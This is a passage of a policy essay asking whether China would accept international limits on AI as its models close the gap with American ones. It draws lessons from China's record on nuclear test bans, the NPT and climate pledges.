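Research that AI speeds up is even harder to compare. A better model can write the code for experiments and help build its successor, so a small lead might grow. Kimi K3 was at the frontier in one relevant skill, writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. That skill would help Moonshot's researchers most if they had plenty of chips to run experiments on.

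Faster progress also makes each month of lag a larger gap in ability. If the frontier gains 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, roughly OpenAI's recent pace by scaling01's estimate, a five-month lag is about 6 points. At Anthropic's pace of 25 points a year, it is more than 10. In December 2025 the best Chinese models were almost 9 points, or about eight months, behind Gemini 3 Pro. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by the equivalent of four months, according to Epoch AI, but by an average of 8 points. The lag in months halved while the gap in points barely changed, because the frontier was moving faster. K3 then narrowed the gap to about 4.5 points behind Fable 5.

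### The position at the end of 2026

Using advanced American chips in data centres abroad and distilling American models had helped Chinese companies keep up. A Commerce Department licensing rule that took effect on 19 November aims to keep them from using large numbers of those chips abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic had also become better at blocking distillation by then.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the companies, reported that the effects appeared almost at once. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but did not, partly because of the defences against distillation, and the new rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas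 computing power. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) also named DeepSeek among the companies with stalled models.

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimated that Chinese models could lag American ones by up to nine months. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, described the American lead as growing to nine months, from between three and six. These are forecasts, and Chinese developers have worked around restrictions before. On 23 November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

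Judging by test scores, China's lag was shrinking until about September. It had probably begun to grow by December, though the evidence for that, which comes from delays and forecasts, is weaker.

Chinese companies had caught up in much of what ordinary customers notice. People liked their models' answers almost as much as those of American models, the models were competitive at building websites and often cheaper, and anyone could download some of the best. In general ability, the models were probably about five to eight months behind the best American models on the market, and they were further behind the unreleased ones. Chinese companies were clearly behind in hacking capability and very far behind in compute. A security ministry would care most about those two areas, so the view that China will soften its position as it catches up has not yet been properly tested.

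If the payoff model is right that the expected lag matters more than the present one, Beijing should find a freeze more attractive when it expects to fall further behind. But American restrictions on chips and models would be the reason it was falling behind, so it would be even harder to persuade Chinese leaders that an American proposal for restraint was meant to do anything other than keep China behind.

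## What China's nuclear record shows

Chinese leaders made much the same complaint about nuclear weapons in the 1960s, when they denounced the main nuclear treaties as a superpower plot to keep China weak. By the end of 1996, China had joined one of those treaties and signed a new one under which it stopped testing its own bombs. Its arsenal was still tiny compared with America's, so catching up cannot fully explain the change.

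### From denunciation to membership

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain concluded the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 25 July 1963, banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. During the talks, the official news agency of China, which had not yet tested a bomb, accused Washington of trying to stop China becoming a nuclear power and of exploiting Beijing's quarrel with Moscow to get Soviet help, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *China Claims Split Is Helping U.S*. In August Peking Radio called the treaty an attempt "to bind China hand and foot". The State Department dismissed this as propaganda, NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge* reported.

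The charge was partly true. Testing underground is harder than testing in the open air, so the ban most hindered countries new to testing. Declassified American records also show that in July 1963 President Kennedy had his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about limiting or preventing China's nuclear development. Khrushchev did not take up the idea.

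China responded with a bigger proposal. It called for every country to prohibit and destroy nuclear weapons completely, and for a summit of all heads of government to discuss this, according to the text in Peking Review (1963), a Chinese weekly for foreign readers. China had no nuclear weapons at the time, so abolition would have required no sacrifice from it.

China exploded its first nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued the same day, called the test ban "a big fraud to fool the people of the world". In it, China said it wanted to break the nuclear powers' monopoly and promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It also argued that the nuclear powers were haughty because "they have it and you don't", and that complete prohibition would become more likely once their opponents had the bomb too. This argument is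 very close to the softening view.

The next treaty was the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which divides the world into states that may keep nuclear weapons for the time being and states that promise never to acquire them. China qualified for the first group because it had exploded a nuclear device before the treaty's cutoff of 1 January 1967, but Beijing still denounced the treaty. A commentator in People's Daily, in an article published in English in Peking Review (1968), called it a "thoroughly unequal treaty" and part of an "anti-China plot". The commentator objected that it would take away other countries' right to develop nuclear weapons for self-defence and restrict their peaceful use of atomic energy. China was thus claiming development rights on behalf of countries that did not yet have the bomb.

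The same commentator boasted that the superpowers' monopoly "was broken long ago". China was therefore still complaining about the monopoly after it had ended, as people who expect it to keep talking of containment after the AI gap closes would predict. But China was still nowhere near equal to the superpowers, and it had bad relations with both, so it had other reasons to feel surrounded.

China's position then changed slowly, and it sometimes changed its conduct before its commitments. It carried out its last atmospheric test in 1980 and promised in 1986 not to resume such tests, although it never signed the treaty it had called a fraud. The table shows the main steps and what each meant for China's own weapons.

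| Year | China's decision | Limit on its own weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Denounces the Partial Test Ban Treaty | None |
| 1968 | Denounces the NPT | None |
| 1984 | Joins the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | None |
| 1992 | Joins the NPT as a nuclear-weapon state | No numerical limit |
| 1996 | Stops testing and signs the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Cannot test new warheads |
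| 2004 | Joins the Nuclear Suppliers Group | None |

Only the 1996 decision limited what China could do to improve its own arsenal. The other agreements mainly governed civilian nuclear activity and what China could sell or give to other countries. The AI equivalent of most of this record would be a promise not to help others build dangerous models. Beijing could make that promise without slowing China's own AI development.

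China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries set rules among themselves outside the United Nations. Chinese officials condemn this kind of arrangement in AI. In 2016 China opposed India's admission to the group on the ground that India had not signed the NPT. China's objection to exclusive groups seems to depend a good deal on whether it is a member.

### Why Beijing joined

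The privileges of a nuclear-weapon state do not explain why China refused to join the NPT for more than 20 years and then joined. They were a good reason to join, but China could have had them from the beginning.

The timing fits much better with China's effort to repair its image after its army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989 and Western governments imposed sanctions. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (2000), say it is no coincidence that China signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty during this effort. France announced in June 1991 that it would join, which would have left China as the only recognised nuclear power outside the treaty. Two months later, China announced that it would join too. Zhan (2022), in *China and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968-1992)*, puts more emphasis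 on China's rising status after the Cold War, when arms control gave it a way to deal with other major powers.

Sha Zukang, later China's chief negotiator on the test ban, gives a similar account of the reasoning in the Wilson Center's *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (2016). He says that China had no hand in writing the NPT and at first saw no reason to join. He says China changed its position because the superpowers were making agreements, the trend was clear, and a big country should at least show willingness. Sha gets some dates wrong, including those of China's entry into the IAEA and the NPT, so the interview is more useful for motives than for chronology.

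In *Ascending Order* (2022), Rohan Mukherjee explains such choices by arguing that rising powers want equal status with the established ones. They will support institutions that constrain them if membership is open and the procedures are fair, and will often challenge institutions that exclude them. If he is right, giving China a say in AI rules could do more to soften its position than further technical progress would.

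The evidence that American pressure changed China's behaviour is strongest for exports. In the 1980s China gave extensive help to Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme and sold missiles to Iran. *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros 2002), a doctoral dissertation based partly on ten months of research in Beijing, argues that American incentives and penalties best explain why such sales declined. The United States imposed sanctions six times and offered access to technology, including civilian nuclear technology under an agreement that had been dormant since 1985. To bring that agreement into force, President Clinton had to certify that China was not spreading nuclear weapons technology, and China made a series of promises in return.

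The pressure worked less well on missiles, and Medeiros identifies reasons for this inside China. Chinese officials accepted the case against spreading nuclear weapons more readily than the case against selling missiles. The government also needed enough trained people and enforceable export rules to keep its promises. Medeiros found that many Chinese came to regard some of these promises as political commitments that depended on good relations with Washington. American plans for missile defence also made Beijing less willing to engage in arms control, because it saw them as a threat to its core security. In July 2024 China suspended arms control talks with the United States over American weapons sales to Taiwan, as one would expect from Medeiros's account.

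Chinese officials also learned more about arms control. Sha recalls that China once saw the IAEA as a "watchdog" for the developed countries, but came to favour it after the agency helped China's nuclear industry meet technical standards. A community of arms control specialists formed in the ministries, the military and the universities, and the Foreign Ministry created an arms control department in 1997. Nicola Horsburgh's 2015 book *China and Global Nuclear Order* describes the whole history as a move from estrangement to active engagement. But learning is hard to treat as the cause of China's joining, because it was partly a result. China needed specialists because it had started to negotiate, and they then gave it reasons to go further.

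Sha's account of the 1995 NPT negotiations shows how this could work. The treaty's members had to decide whether to extend the treaty for a fixed period or indefinitely. Sha was effectively leading the Chinese delegation in New York, and had worked for an indefinite extension for almost three years. Then he discovered that Beijing had decided to support 25 years at most. Officials at home had argued, among other things, that an indefinite extension would let the nuclear powers keep their weapons forever.

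Sha says he persuaded them to reverse the decision. He argued that an indefinite extension was certain to pass, since more than 90 of the 178 members already sponsored it, and that China would be opposing many friendly developing countries. He also argued that a 25-year limit would invite other states to start preparing their own weapons, which would be bad for China. Sha's account gives him the credit, but if it is accurate, he won by appealing to China's interests and did not need to show that the treaty was fair.

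### What the test ban cost

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) after about 45 tests, when the United States had carried out more than 1,000. This is the strongest counterexample to the idea that a trailing state rejects limits until it has caught up.

Alastair Iain Johnston made the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty a central example in a study of why states sometimes cooperate against their material power interests. A nuclear test shows whether a new design works and produces data for computer models of later designs. When all testing stops, a country with data from 1,000 explosions can simulate far more than China can with data from 45. The treaty therefore reduced China's relative power, although it imposed the same rule on everyone. *Implications of a Comprehensive Test Ban for China's Security Policy*, a Stanford University paper, compared how mature each nuclear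 power's programme was and how well each had prepared for the end of testing, and similarly concluded that a ban would constrain China the most.

Johnston's *Social States* offers an explanation other than power. It describes three ways that taking part in international institutions can change a state's behaviour. Officials may copy what others do, respond to praise and shame, or be persuaded that others are right. Johnston thinks the test ban is mainly a case of praise and shame. China cared about its reputation as a responsible power, and blocking a treaty that nearly everyone wanted would have badly damaged that reputation.

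By early 1996 China was the only recognised nuclear power still testing. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which lie near its test site at Lop Nor, protested formally. Gill and Medeiros describe "deep reservations" among the scientists and soldiers responsible for the weapons, and conclude that international pressure and a divided internal debate drove China's decision to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. They also call the treaty the first multilateral agreement in which China accepted a verifiable cap on its own weapons capabilities.

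The main rival explanation is that China had finished the tests it needed. It carried out a test on 5 October 1993, the day it promised to work for a treaty by 1996. It then tested once or twice a year during the Geneva talks, according to Johnson (2013), in *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice*. Beijing used consecutive sentences of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (1996) to announce the test of 8 June 1996 and declare its support for a test ban. It carried out its last test on 29 July and announced a moratorium the same day. According to Our China Story's *Chinese government suspended nuclear testing*, Beijing explained that it had built a streamlined and effective nuclear force for self-defence.

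China fitted as much testing as it could into the time available, but more tests could still have been useful to it. France also rushed through six final tests, and some analysts thought China had called off a test in the autumn of 1995 to limit the damage to its relations with Japan. Beijing probably had warheads it trusted by 1996 and gave up the chance to make them much better. Zou Yunhua's *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, published by CISAC at Stanford in 1998, combines the two explanations. It lists China's effective deterrent among the reasons for signing the treaty, along with the trend of world opinion and the priority of economic development, which required a peaceful environment.

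Financial pressure is harder to reconcile with Johnston's explanation. Japan suspended grants to China after a nuclear test in May 1995 and froze them for the rest of that year after another in August. In 1996 it considered freezing its much larger loans too, but decided against it. Soon after China signed the treaty, the two countries began negotiating a loan package worth about $5.3 billion. The American government also pressed China. A former Chinese negotiator wrote in China Daily (2014) that this pressure was great, although the same article listed Britain and France among its targets. These rewards and threats mattered, but they seem small compared with a permanent disadvantage in a country's most important weapon. Johnston's explanation is still the best one for why China signed at all, while the state of China's deterrent explains why it was able to.

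China's signing of the test ban counts against a simple version of the view that China softens as it catches up. The ban was a freeze that let the United States keep everything it had already learned, so China could in good faith have called it containment. Instead, China signed when it had a little over 200 warheads and the United States had about 11,000.

However, China's commitment is weaker than its signature suggests. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, and it has never entered into force. Late in the talks, China pushed hard for protection against abuse of on-site inspections and insisted that every state capable of testing must join before the treaty became binding. The final text requires ratification by 44 named states, so any one of them can keep it from taking effect. Sha nevertheless considers the ban a success in practice, because the five nuclear powers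 stopped testing. He adds that China has 12 of the stations that monitor the world for explosions.

American officials dispute part of that record, alleging that China tested in 2020. The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* notes that the line between a very small explosion and none is hard to police. A state can also muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a practice called decoupling, which the treaty does not define (Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies, 2026). Horschig (April 2025) found only limited public evidence that China, Russia or the United States was seriously considering a return to explosive testing. If the allegation is true, China broke its moratorium by a small amount but still gave up the large tests it used to develop its arsenal.

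### The Soviet path to SALT

The Soviet Union is a better example of a trailing state that agreed to limits once it had caught up. In 1946 the United States proposed to put atomic energy under an international authority and then give up its bombs. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted the Americans to disarm first. In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed a verified freeze on strategic nuclear missiles and bombers. Moscow rejected the freeze, which would have made the large American lead in long-range missiles permanent.

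Soviet factories then built missiles very quickly. Around 1970, when the two governments were already negotiating, the Soviet Union overtook the United States in land-based intercontinental missiles. In May 1972 President Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, signed the first strategic arms limits, known as SALT I. One agreement restricted missile defences. The other froze the number of missile launchers for five years, leaving the Soviet Union with about 1,600 on land and the United States with 1,054.

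The United States still had more warheads and more heavy bombers, so the two sides were only roughly equal. Each could point to a measure on which it led, and that probably made the bargain easier to defend at home. Chinese and American officials could do the same with AI if China led in the use of cheap open-weight models while the United States led in hacking and compute.

The American position had to change as well. After taking office in 1969, Nixon began to speak of "sufficiency" instead of superiority. That fits the payoff model, in which a leading country that expects to gain much more ground refuses a freeze.

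SALT does not prove that Moscow needed parity before it would accept limits. Moscow signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the NPT while it was behind, and it agreed in 1968 to hold talks on strategic weapons, before its missile force had fully caught up. The NPT helped it by keeping nuclear weapons out of West German hands. The Soviet record suggests that a trailing state can accept many limits but will refuse those that would lock in its inferiority in the weapons it cares about most.

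SALT capped launchers but did not stop either country from putting several warheads on each missile, so the number of strategic warheads kept rising.

### China's refusal of reduction talks

China has never joined negotiations to reduce nuclear arsenals. It has always said that the two largest nuclear powers must go first. Sha recalls arguing about this with Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the 1995 NPT conference. Dhanapala thought China should set an example by disarming first. Sha replied that the superpowers should start and that China, France and Britain would follow.

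China's conditions for joining nuclear arms talks have changed over time. Gill and Medeiros record that in the early 1980s China said it would consider joining once the United States and the Soviet Union had cut their arsenals by half. By 1988 it wanted "drastic" or "substantial" cuts. By 2000 it seemed likely to add conditions about the quality of the weapons as well as their number.

Washington and Moscow have since cut their arsenals by much more than the original condition required. The United States had more than 20,000 warheads in the early 1980s and the Soviet Union had more than 30,000. In January 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the American military stockpile was about 3,700 and the Russian one about 4,300. China had about 600, roughly twice as many as five years earlier. The Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030.

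New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. China's Foreign Ministry responded that Chinese forces were not on the same scale as American and Russian forces, and that China would not join disarmament negotiations at this stage.

The United States still has about six warheads for every Chinese one, so China's refusal fits the idea that trailing states reject limits. But China accepted a limit in 1996, when it signed the test ban and the ratio was nearly fifty to one. The gap has narrowed greatly since then, and China is no more willing to negotiate. One possible reason is that it expects to keep closing the gap, and a cap today would stop it. If so, it may become interested in talks once it has built what it wants, as the Soviet Union did. Its changing conditions for talks suggest otherwise. China asked for a 50% cut, got much more,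 and still declined, so it may find being behind too useful an excuse to give up.

Other explanations are more sympathetic. A small arsenal deters an attack only if some of it would survive, and keeping the weapons' locations secret helps protect them. Gill and Medeiros describe the Chinese military's long habit of concealing its capabilities as a form of deterrence. A treaty that counts missiles requires inspectors to know where the missiles are, so the weaker side takes a greater risk by admitting inspectors. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019), a University of Maryland paper, disputes the claim that China is "just not interested" in arms control. It attributes the lack of a breakthrough under President Obama to different approaches to arms control, and says advances in space, cyber and other non-nuclear weapons made the problem worse.

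American experts also disagree about why the arsenal is growing. *The Arms Controllers Are Back*, an article in The American Spectator, summarises and attacks an argument by Taylor Fravel and two co-authors. They think China is reacting to changes in American nuclear strategy that it finds threatening, and that American restraint might lead to Chinese restraint. The article replies that the same idea failed with the Soviet Union. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) contrasts the "minimalist" approach of Deng Xiaoping's time with Xi's expansion, and fears a belligerent China obsessed with status.

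The earlier restraint was a choice. In the mid-1990s, Johnston estimated in *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization* that China already had the technical capacity to double or triple its nuclear forces. He expected its decision to depend on military doctrine, resources, arms control commitments and US actions. China waited about two decades before using that capacity on a large scale, and has now expanded its forces by about as much as Johnston thought possible. The test ban could not prevent this expansion, because a country can make many copies of a warhead it has already tested.

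### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

China could accept the test ban although it was much weaker than the United States, because a country needs only enough warheads to deter an attack. If a few dozen would survive a first strike and destroy the attacker's cities, even an attacker with thousands of warheads has a strong reason not to start. Extra warheads provide some insurance against better American missiles and defences, but each adds less than the one before. China could therefore lose relative power by accepting the ban in 1996 and still be secure.

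AI has no agreed equivalent of a sufficient nuclear arsenal. No Chinese official can say that a certain number of chips or a certain benchmark score is enough, because a rival's better model might find flaws in Chinese software, speed up weapons research or help build a still better model. The economic uses of AI have no obvious limit either. A freeze that left China five months behind might be harmless or decisive, and Chinese leaders cannot know which. They may well be less willing to accept inferiority in AI than they were in nuclear weapons.

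The two governments could still agree on a ceiling that rules out AI systems nobody knows how to control, without deciding how much AI is enough for security. They would have to agree on which systems those are and on the danger they pose, whereas in 1996 everyone already knew what a nuclear explosion does.

AI restraint is also harder to verify than a nuclear test ban. Seismic stations can detect a sizeable underground explosion from another continent. A training run produces no such signal, so checking on one raises the problem of intrusive inspections that Coe and Vaynman describe. China objected to the possible abuse of inspections even under the test ban, where inspectors would mostly have examined the sites of suspected explosions.

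The social pressure that Johnston describes could also work for AI, but the conditions for it do not yet exist. By early 1996 the other nuclear powers had all stopped testing, most countries wanted a ban, and China was visibly the exception. No leading AI power has stopped training frontier models. If the United States asked China to stop while American companies continued, the United States would be the one shamed. An American pause, backed by many countries that have no frontier models, would put China in a position similar to the one it faced over nuclear testing.

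A limit on one kind of AI progress would leave others open, as the nuclear test ban did. The ban restricted the quality of warheads but not their number, and China eventually built more. A cap on the compute used to train a single model would leave both countries free to run many more copies of the models they already had.

China's own proposals have been fairly consistent. In 1964, as a first step towards abolition, it asked the nuclear powers to promise not to use their weapons, and 60 years later it was still proposing a treaty against first use. It has preferred rules on how nuclear weapons are used to rules on how many a state may have. Rules on use require the same promise from every state, whatever the size of its arsenal. If it approaches AI the same way, China would probably offer limits on how states may use their models long before it discussed limits on how capable those models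 may be.

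## What China's climate record shows

China accepted a nuclear test ban while its arsenal was still tiny, but it refused international limits on its carbon dioxide emissions for years after becoming the world's largest emitter in about 2006. In 2014 it first promised that its emissions would stop growing, and in 2025 it first promised to cut them by a stated amount.

Being the largest emitter of CO2 is different from leading in a technology. It makes emissions limits more expensive for a country, but it also makes that country indispensable to any effective climate agreement. The closest equivalent to catching up with the United States in AI is China's lead in solar panels, batteries and electric cars, which came after it became the largest emitter.

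The table gives rounded figures for CO2 from fossil fuels and cement.

| Year | China's decision | China's emissions (billion tonnes) | Multiple of US emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Refuses binding limits and outside monitoring at Copenhagen | 8 | 1.4 |
| 2014 | Announces, with the United States, a peak around 2030 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 2015 | Adopts the Paris Agreement | 10 | 1.8 |
| 2020 | Pledges carbon neutrality before 2060 | 11 | 2.3 |
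| 2025 | Promises a cut of 7–10% from the peak by 2035 | 12 | 2.5 |

### From Copenhagen to Paris

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding emissions limits for developed countries only. At the UN summit in Copenhagen in December 2009, American and European leaders wanted commitments from China too. China had brought a voluntary target to cut the CO2 it emitted per unit of economic output by 40–45% between 2005 and 2020. Such a target slows the growth of emissions without capping them. An economy that grows by 8% a year more than triples in 15 years, so its emissions would rise by about 75% even with a 45% cut per unit of output.

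China refused almost everything beyond that. According to Brookings' *Climate change and China's global responsibilities*, China rejected any specific targets for 2050, for either industrialised or developing countries. It would not support a call to develop a binding treaty in the coming year, and it resisted any wording that might lead to international verification until the last minute.

China opposed climate targets for rich countries because, combined with a global target, they implied a tight limit on China without mentioning it. Dialogue Earth's *When China said no* describes China's firm opposition to a goal of halving global emissions from their 1990 level by 2050, which came with an 80% cut for developed countries. In 1990 the world emitted about 23 billion tonnes of CO2 from fossil fuels, of which developed countries produced about 15 billion. By rough arithmetic, the proposal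 would have allowed the world about 11.5 billion tonnes in 2050 and developed countries 3 billion. All other countries would have had to share the remaining 8.5 billion, which is little more than China alone emitted in 2009.

China's arguments about climate were similar to its current claim that it has a right to develop AI. The Nation's *Climate Clash in Cancún* reported from the 2010 summit in Cancún that Chinese speakers pointed out their country emitted much less per person than the United States and had emitted less over its history. They added that almost a quarter of China's emissions came from making goods for the West. Ding Zhongli, a vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued on state television the same year that the right to emit was a right to develop.

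Monitoring caused an equally bitter dispute. The United States offered to contribute to a $100 billion fund for poor countries if all major nations accepted binding cuts and "transparent verification". In *China Fears Climate Change Openness*, Lee calls the offer a clever trap for China's premier, Wen Jiabao, because everyone in the room knew the condition was aimed at China. China eventually agreed to international "consultations and analysis" of its own reports, on terms that protected its sovereignty.

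At the time, the Carnegie Endowment blamed China for delaying the talks by refusing monitoring, but it also blamed the United States, whose negotiators had no mandate from Congress. It suggested that countries might have promised more if they had known from the start that their pledges would not be binding.

The next agreements were much closer to that idea. In November 2014 Xi Jinping and President Obama announced their targets together in Beijing. Obama promised to cut American emissions by 26–28% from their 2005 level by 2025. Xi said China intended its CO2 emissions to peak around 2030 and would try to do so earlier, according to the text in China Daily's *China, US promise to reduce emissions* (2014). China had never agreed to a peak before, but Xi did not say how high it would be, and the promise allowed emissions to rise for another 16 years.

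In Paris in December 2015, nearly every country agreed to set its own climate target and to submit a stronger one every five years. The Paris Agreement requires countries to submit targets and report on progress, but not to meet the targets. Outside experts review the reports under rules the agreement describes as "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive". This was more scrutiny than China had wanted in 2009, though far less than inspections would have involved.

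The United States and Europe made many of the concessions between the Copenhagen and Paris climate conferences. They gave up on binding emissions limits and accepted national pledges, which China had preferred all along. China held out and got better terms, the kind of result Kastner, Pearson and Rector's theory predicts when a rising power is indispensable and can live without a deal.

### The pledges of 2020 and 2025

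On 22 September 2020 Xi told the UN General Assembly that China's emissions would peak before 2030 and that the country would become carbon neutral before 2060, removing as much CO2 from the air as it still emitted. On 24 September 2025 he announced that China would cut its net greenhouse gas emissions by 7–10% from their peak by 2035 and would strive to do better.

*China's 2025 NDC* (2025), by the European climate think tank E3G, calls China's 2035 target its first absolute cap on emissions but says it falls short of the country's economic potential. Outside analysts had estimated that China would need a cut of about 30% to match the Paris Agreement, according to Dialogue Earth's *China sets 'conservative' new climate targets*. Good Authority's *China updates its climate commitments, in disappointing fashion* (2025) points out that China also did not specify the peak from which it would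 measure the cut. A higher peak would allow China to emit more in 2035.

The target is also small compared with the cut that is likely to happen anyway. China emitted about 12.3 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2025. If that is the peak, a 7–10% cut would be 0.9 to 1.2 billion tonnes. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 26 November 2026* (2026) reported that the International Energy Agency expects China's stated policies to reduce its energy-related CO2 emissions by 1.9 billion tonnes by 2035. The difference is large, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because the target covers all greenhouse gases.

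Emissions had already stopped growing when Xi made the promise. *China’s quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid* (Myllyvirta, 2026) dates the start of the flat or falling trend to March 2024, 18 months before the speech. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) instead reports two years of slow growth before a projected fall of 0.9% in 2026. Part of that fall comes from lower oil use caused by the conflict with Iran, so it is too early to be sure that emissions have peaked. China also made its 2014 promise during a pause in coal growth, which began in about 2013 and lasted a few years. Both times, Beijing accepted a limit when it already had reason to think it could meet it.

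### Which explanations fit the dates

Air pollution and American diplomacy seem to best explain China's climate promises of 2014 and 2015, while its clean-energy industries better explain what followed.

In January 2013 Beijing suffered some of the worst smog on record, and that September the government ordered cuts in coal use around the capital and other large cities. In March 2014 Premier Li Keqiang declared war on pollution. Burning less coal reduces both soot and CO2, so a promise about CO2 partly committed the government to what it was already doing for its own citizens. Smog explains the later pledges much less well, because the air in Chinese cities was far cleaner by 2020 and filters can remove most of the soot from a coal plant's smoke without removing the CO2.

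American engagement also mattered most in 2014. Xi and Obama announced their targets together, which let Xi present China's as one of two decisions by leading powers, and Obama accepted that China's target would be much looser. But Xi announced the neutrality pledge six weeks before the United States formally left the Paris Agreement for the first time. He announced the 2025 target after President Trump ordered a second withdrawal, and a day after Trump attacked climate policy at the UN. CSIS's *Assessing China's New Climate Commitments* says the 2025 announcement appeared to respond directly to Trump's speech. When Xi and Trump met in September 2026, they largely avoided climate change and agreed a coal deal, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 1 October 2026* (2026). China's emissions were falling at the time. American diplomacy therefore seems to have helped start the change in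 China's policy, but China did not need that diplomacy to keep going.

The industrial explanation fits the later dates well. In 2009 Chinese companies already made many of the world's solar panels but exported most of them, and almost nobody in China was buying electric cars. By September 2026, according to Myllyvirta, electric vehicles made up 67% of passenger car sales and half of heavy truck sales. In the third quarter of that year, China generated 110 terawatt hours more from solar, wind and nuclear power than a year earlier, more than twice the growth in its electricity demand. When clean power grows faster than demand, a country can cut its emissions without using less electricity. China's manufacturers also gain customers when other countries limit their own emissions.

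The interests of China's clean industries don't fully explain its climate policy, however, because they should have led Beijing to choose a stronger target. Down To Earth's *China's new NDC sidesteps climate stardom* raises this puzzle. One answer is that other industries, such as coal, also have influence. Myllyvirta notes that China is still building coal plants at close to record rates, although the average plant runs for fewer and fewer hours. Another answer is that Chinese exporters gain from emissions limits in other countries whether or not China sets a strict limit for itself, so Beijing can promise little at home and press for open markets abroad.

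At the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, China offered a target it had set itself, and it made every later promise the same way. Its preference for setting its own targets therefore cannot explain why the targets became stronger. That preference looks more like a condition for any agreement.

Concern for its reputation probably helped persuade China to promise a peak in its emissions, but the timing is only modest evidence of this. China's conduct at the 2009 Copenhagen summit drew criticism from some of the world's poorest countries, particularly small islands, and China valued their good opinion. Yet it waited nearly five years before making the promise. In August 2026 China was considering a bid to host the 2028 climate summit to improve its reputation as a leader on global warming, according to sources quoted in The Straits Times' *China mulls over bid to host 2028 UN climate talks, sources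 say* (2026), but by November it had ruled this out.

That reversal makes more sense given what a host might have to promise. In Carbon Brief's *Experts* (2026), Kate Logan of the Asia Society Policy Institute says Chinese officials are anxious that the American withdrawal will bring more pressure on them. Shame worked in the nuclear test ban talks because all the other nuclear powers had stopped testing, but in climate policy China can look responsible just by staying in an agreement that the United States has left.

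Fear of climate change does not explain the timing either. The Chinese government published a national assessment of the dangers in 2006, three years before it refused limits at Copenhagen. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 12 November 2026* (2026) reported that in October 2026 China's environment minister, Huang Runqiu, said floods in the Himalayas had proved climate change was a real risk to humanity. China still sought no leading role at that year's summit. This counts against the view that perceived danger matters more than rank, although an AI accident could frighten a government much more suddenly than a warming climate.

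### Status and money

The 1992 UN climate convention left China out of the group of rich countries that must provide *climate finance*, meaning money to help poorer countries cut emissions and cope with warming. Since then, China's emissions per person have overtaken the European Union's and its economy has become the world's second largest, but it has kept its status as a developing country and still refuses any obligation to pay.

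China does give money voluntarily. In 2024 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang said that it had provided and mobilised more than 177 billion yuan ($26.5 billion) for developing countries since 2016, or roughly $3 billion a year. Logan notes that China has published no new totals since then and still insists that developed countries take the lead. Publishing a regular figure would make it easier for others to start expecting China's voluntary contributions.

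The issue came up again at COP31, the UN climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. Countries failed to agree on the summit's main text after the European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected a draft that lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). China had argued in the opening session that a signal of solidarity mattered more than "specific problems". China, Brazil, India and South Africa jointly wanted a new programme on climate finance to focus on developed countries.

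State media then rejected the idea that China should fill the gap left by the United States. Global Times' *What are Western media concealing by shifting the climate spotlight to China?* (2026) objected to the assumption that leadership means "bearing more obligations than others". Two days later, the paper's *With its own climate governance arrears unpaid* (2026) said the West should first remove its discriminatory policies against Chinese new-energy exports if it truly wanted China to contribute more.

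Chinese speakers complained in 2009 that emissions limits would hold back their country's development, and in 2026 that tariffs on electric cars and carbon border taxes were holding back its exports. By 2026 they had largely stopped treating emissions limits as a threat, but they had a new industry to defend and still accused the West of unfairly obstructing China.

China's decision on trade rules in September 2025 shows even more clearly that it can give up a benefit of being a developing country and still call itself one. On 23 September, the day before Xi announced the new climate target, Premier Li Qiang said that China would not seek new "special and differential treatment" in current or future World Trade Organization (WTO) negotiations. In the same statement, Li described China as a "responsible major developing country". Xinhua's *China's decision not to seek new special treatment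 at WTO* (2025) presented the decision as a sign of China's commitment.

WTO agreements contain about 150 provisions for special and differential treatment, according to The Standard's *China will not seek new WTO special and differential treatment*. They give developing countries benefits such as more time to carry out agreements. Lenk, in *China renounces special and differential treatment as a developing country*, explains that the WTO has no legal definition of a developing country, so members declare their own status. China could therefore stop asking for the benefits and still call itself a developing country.

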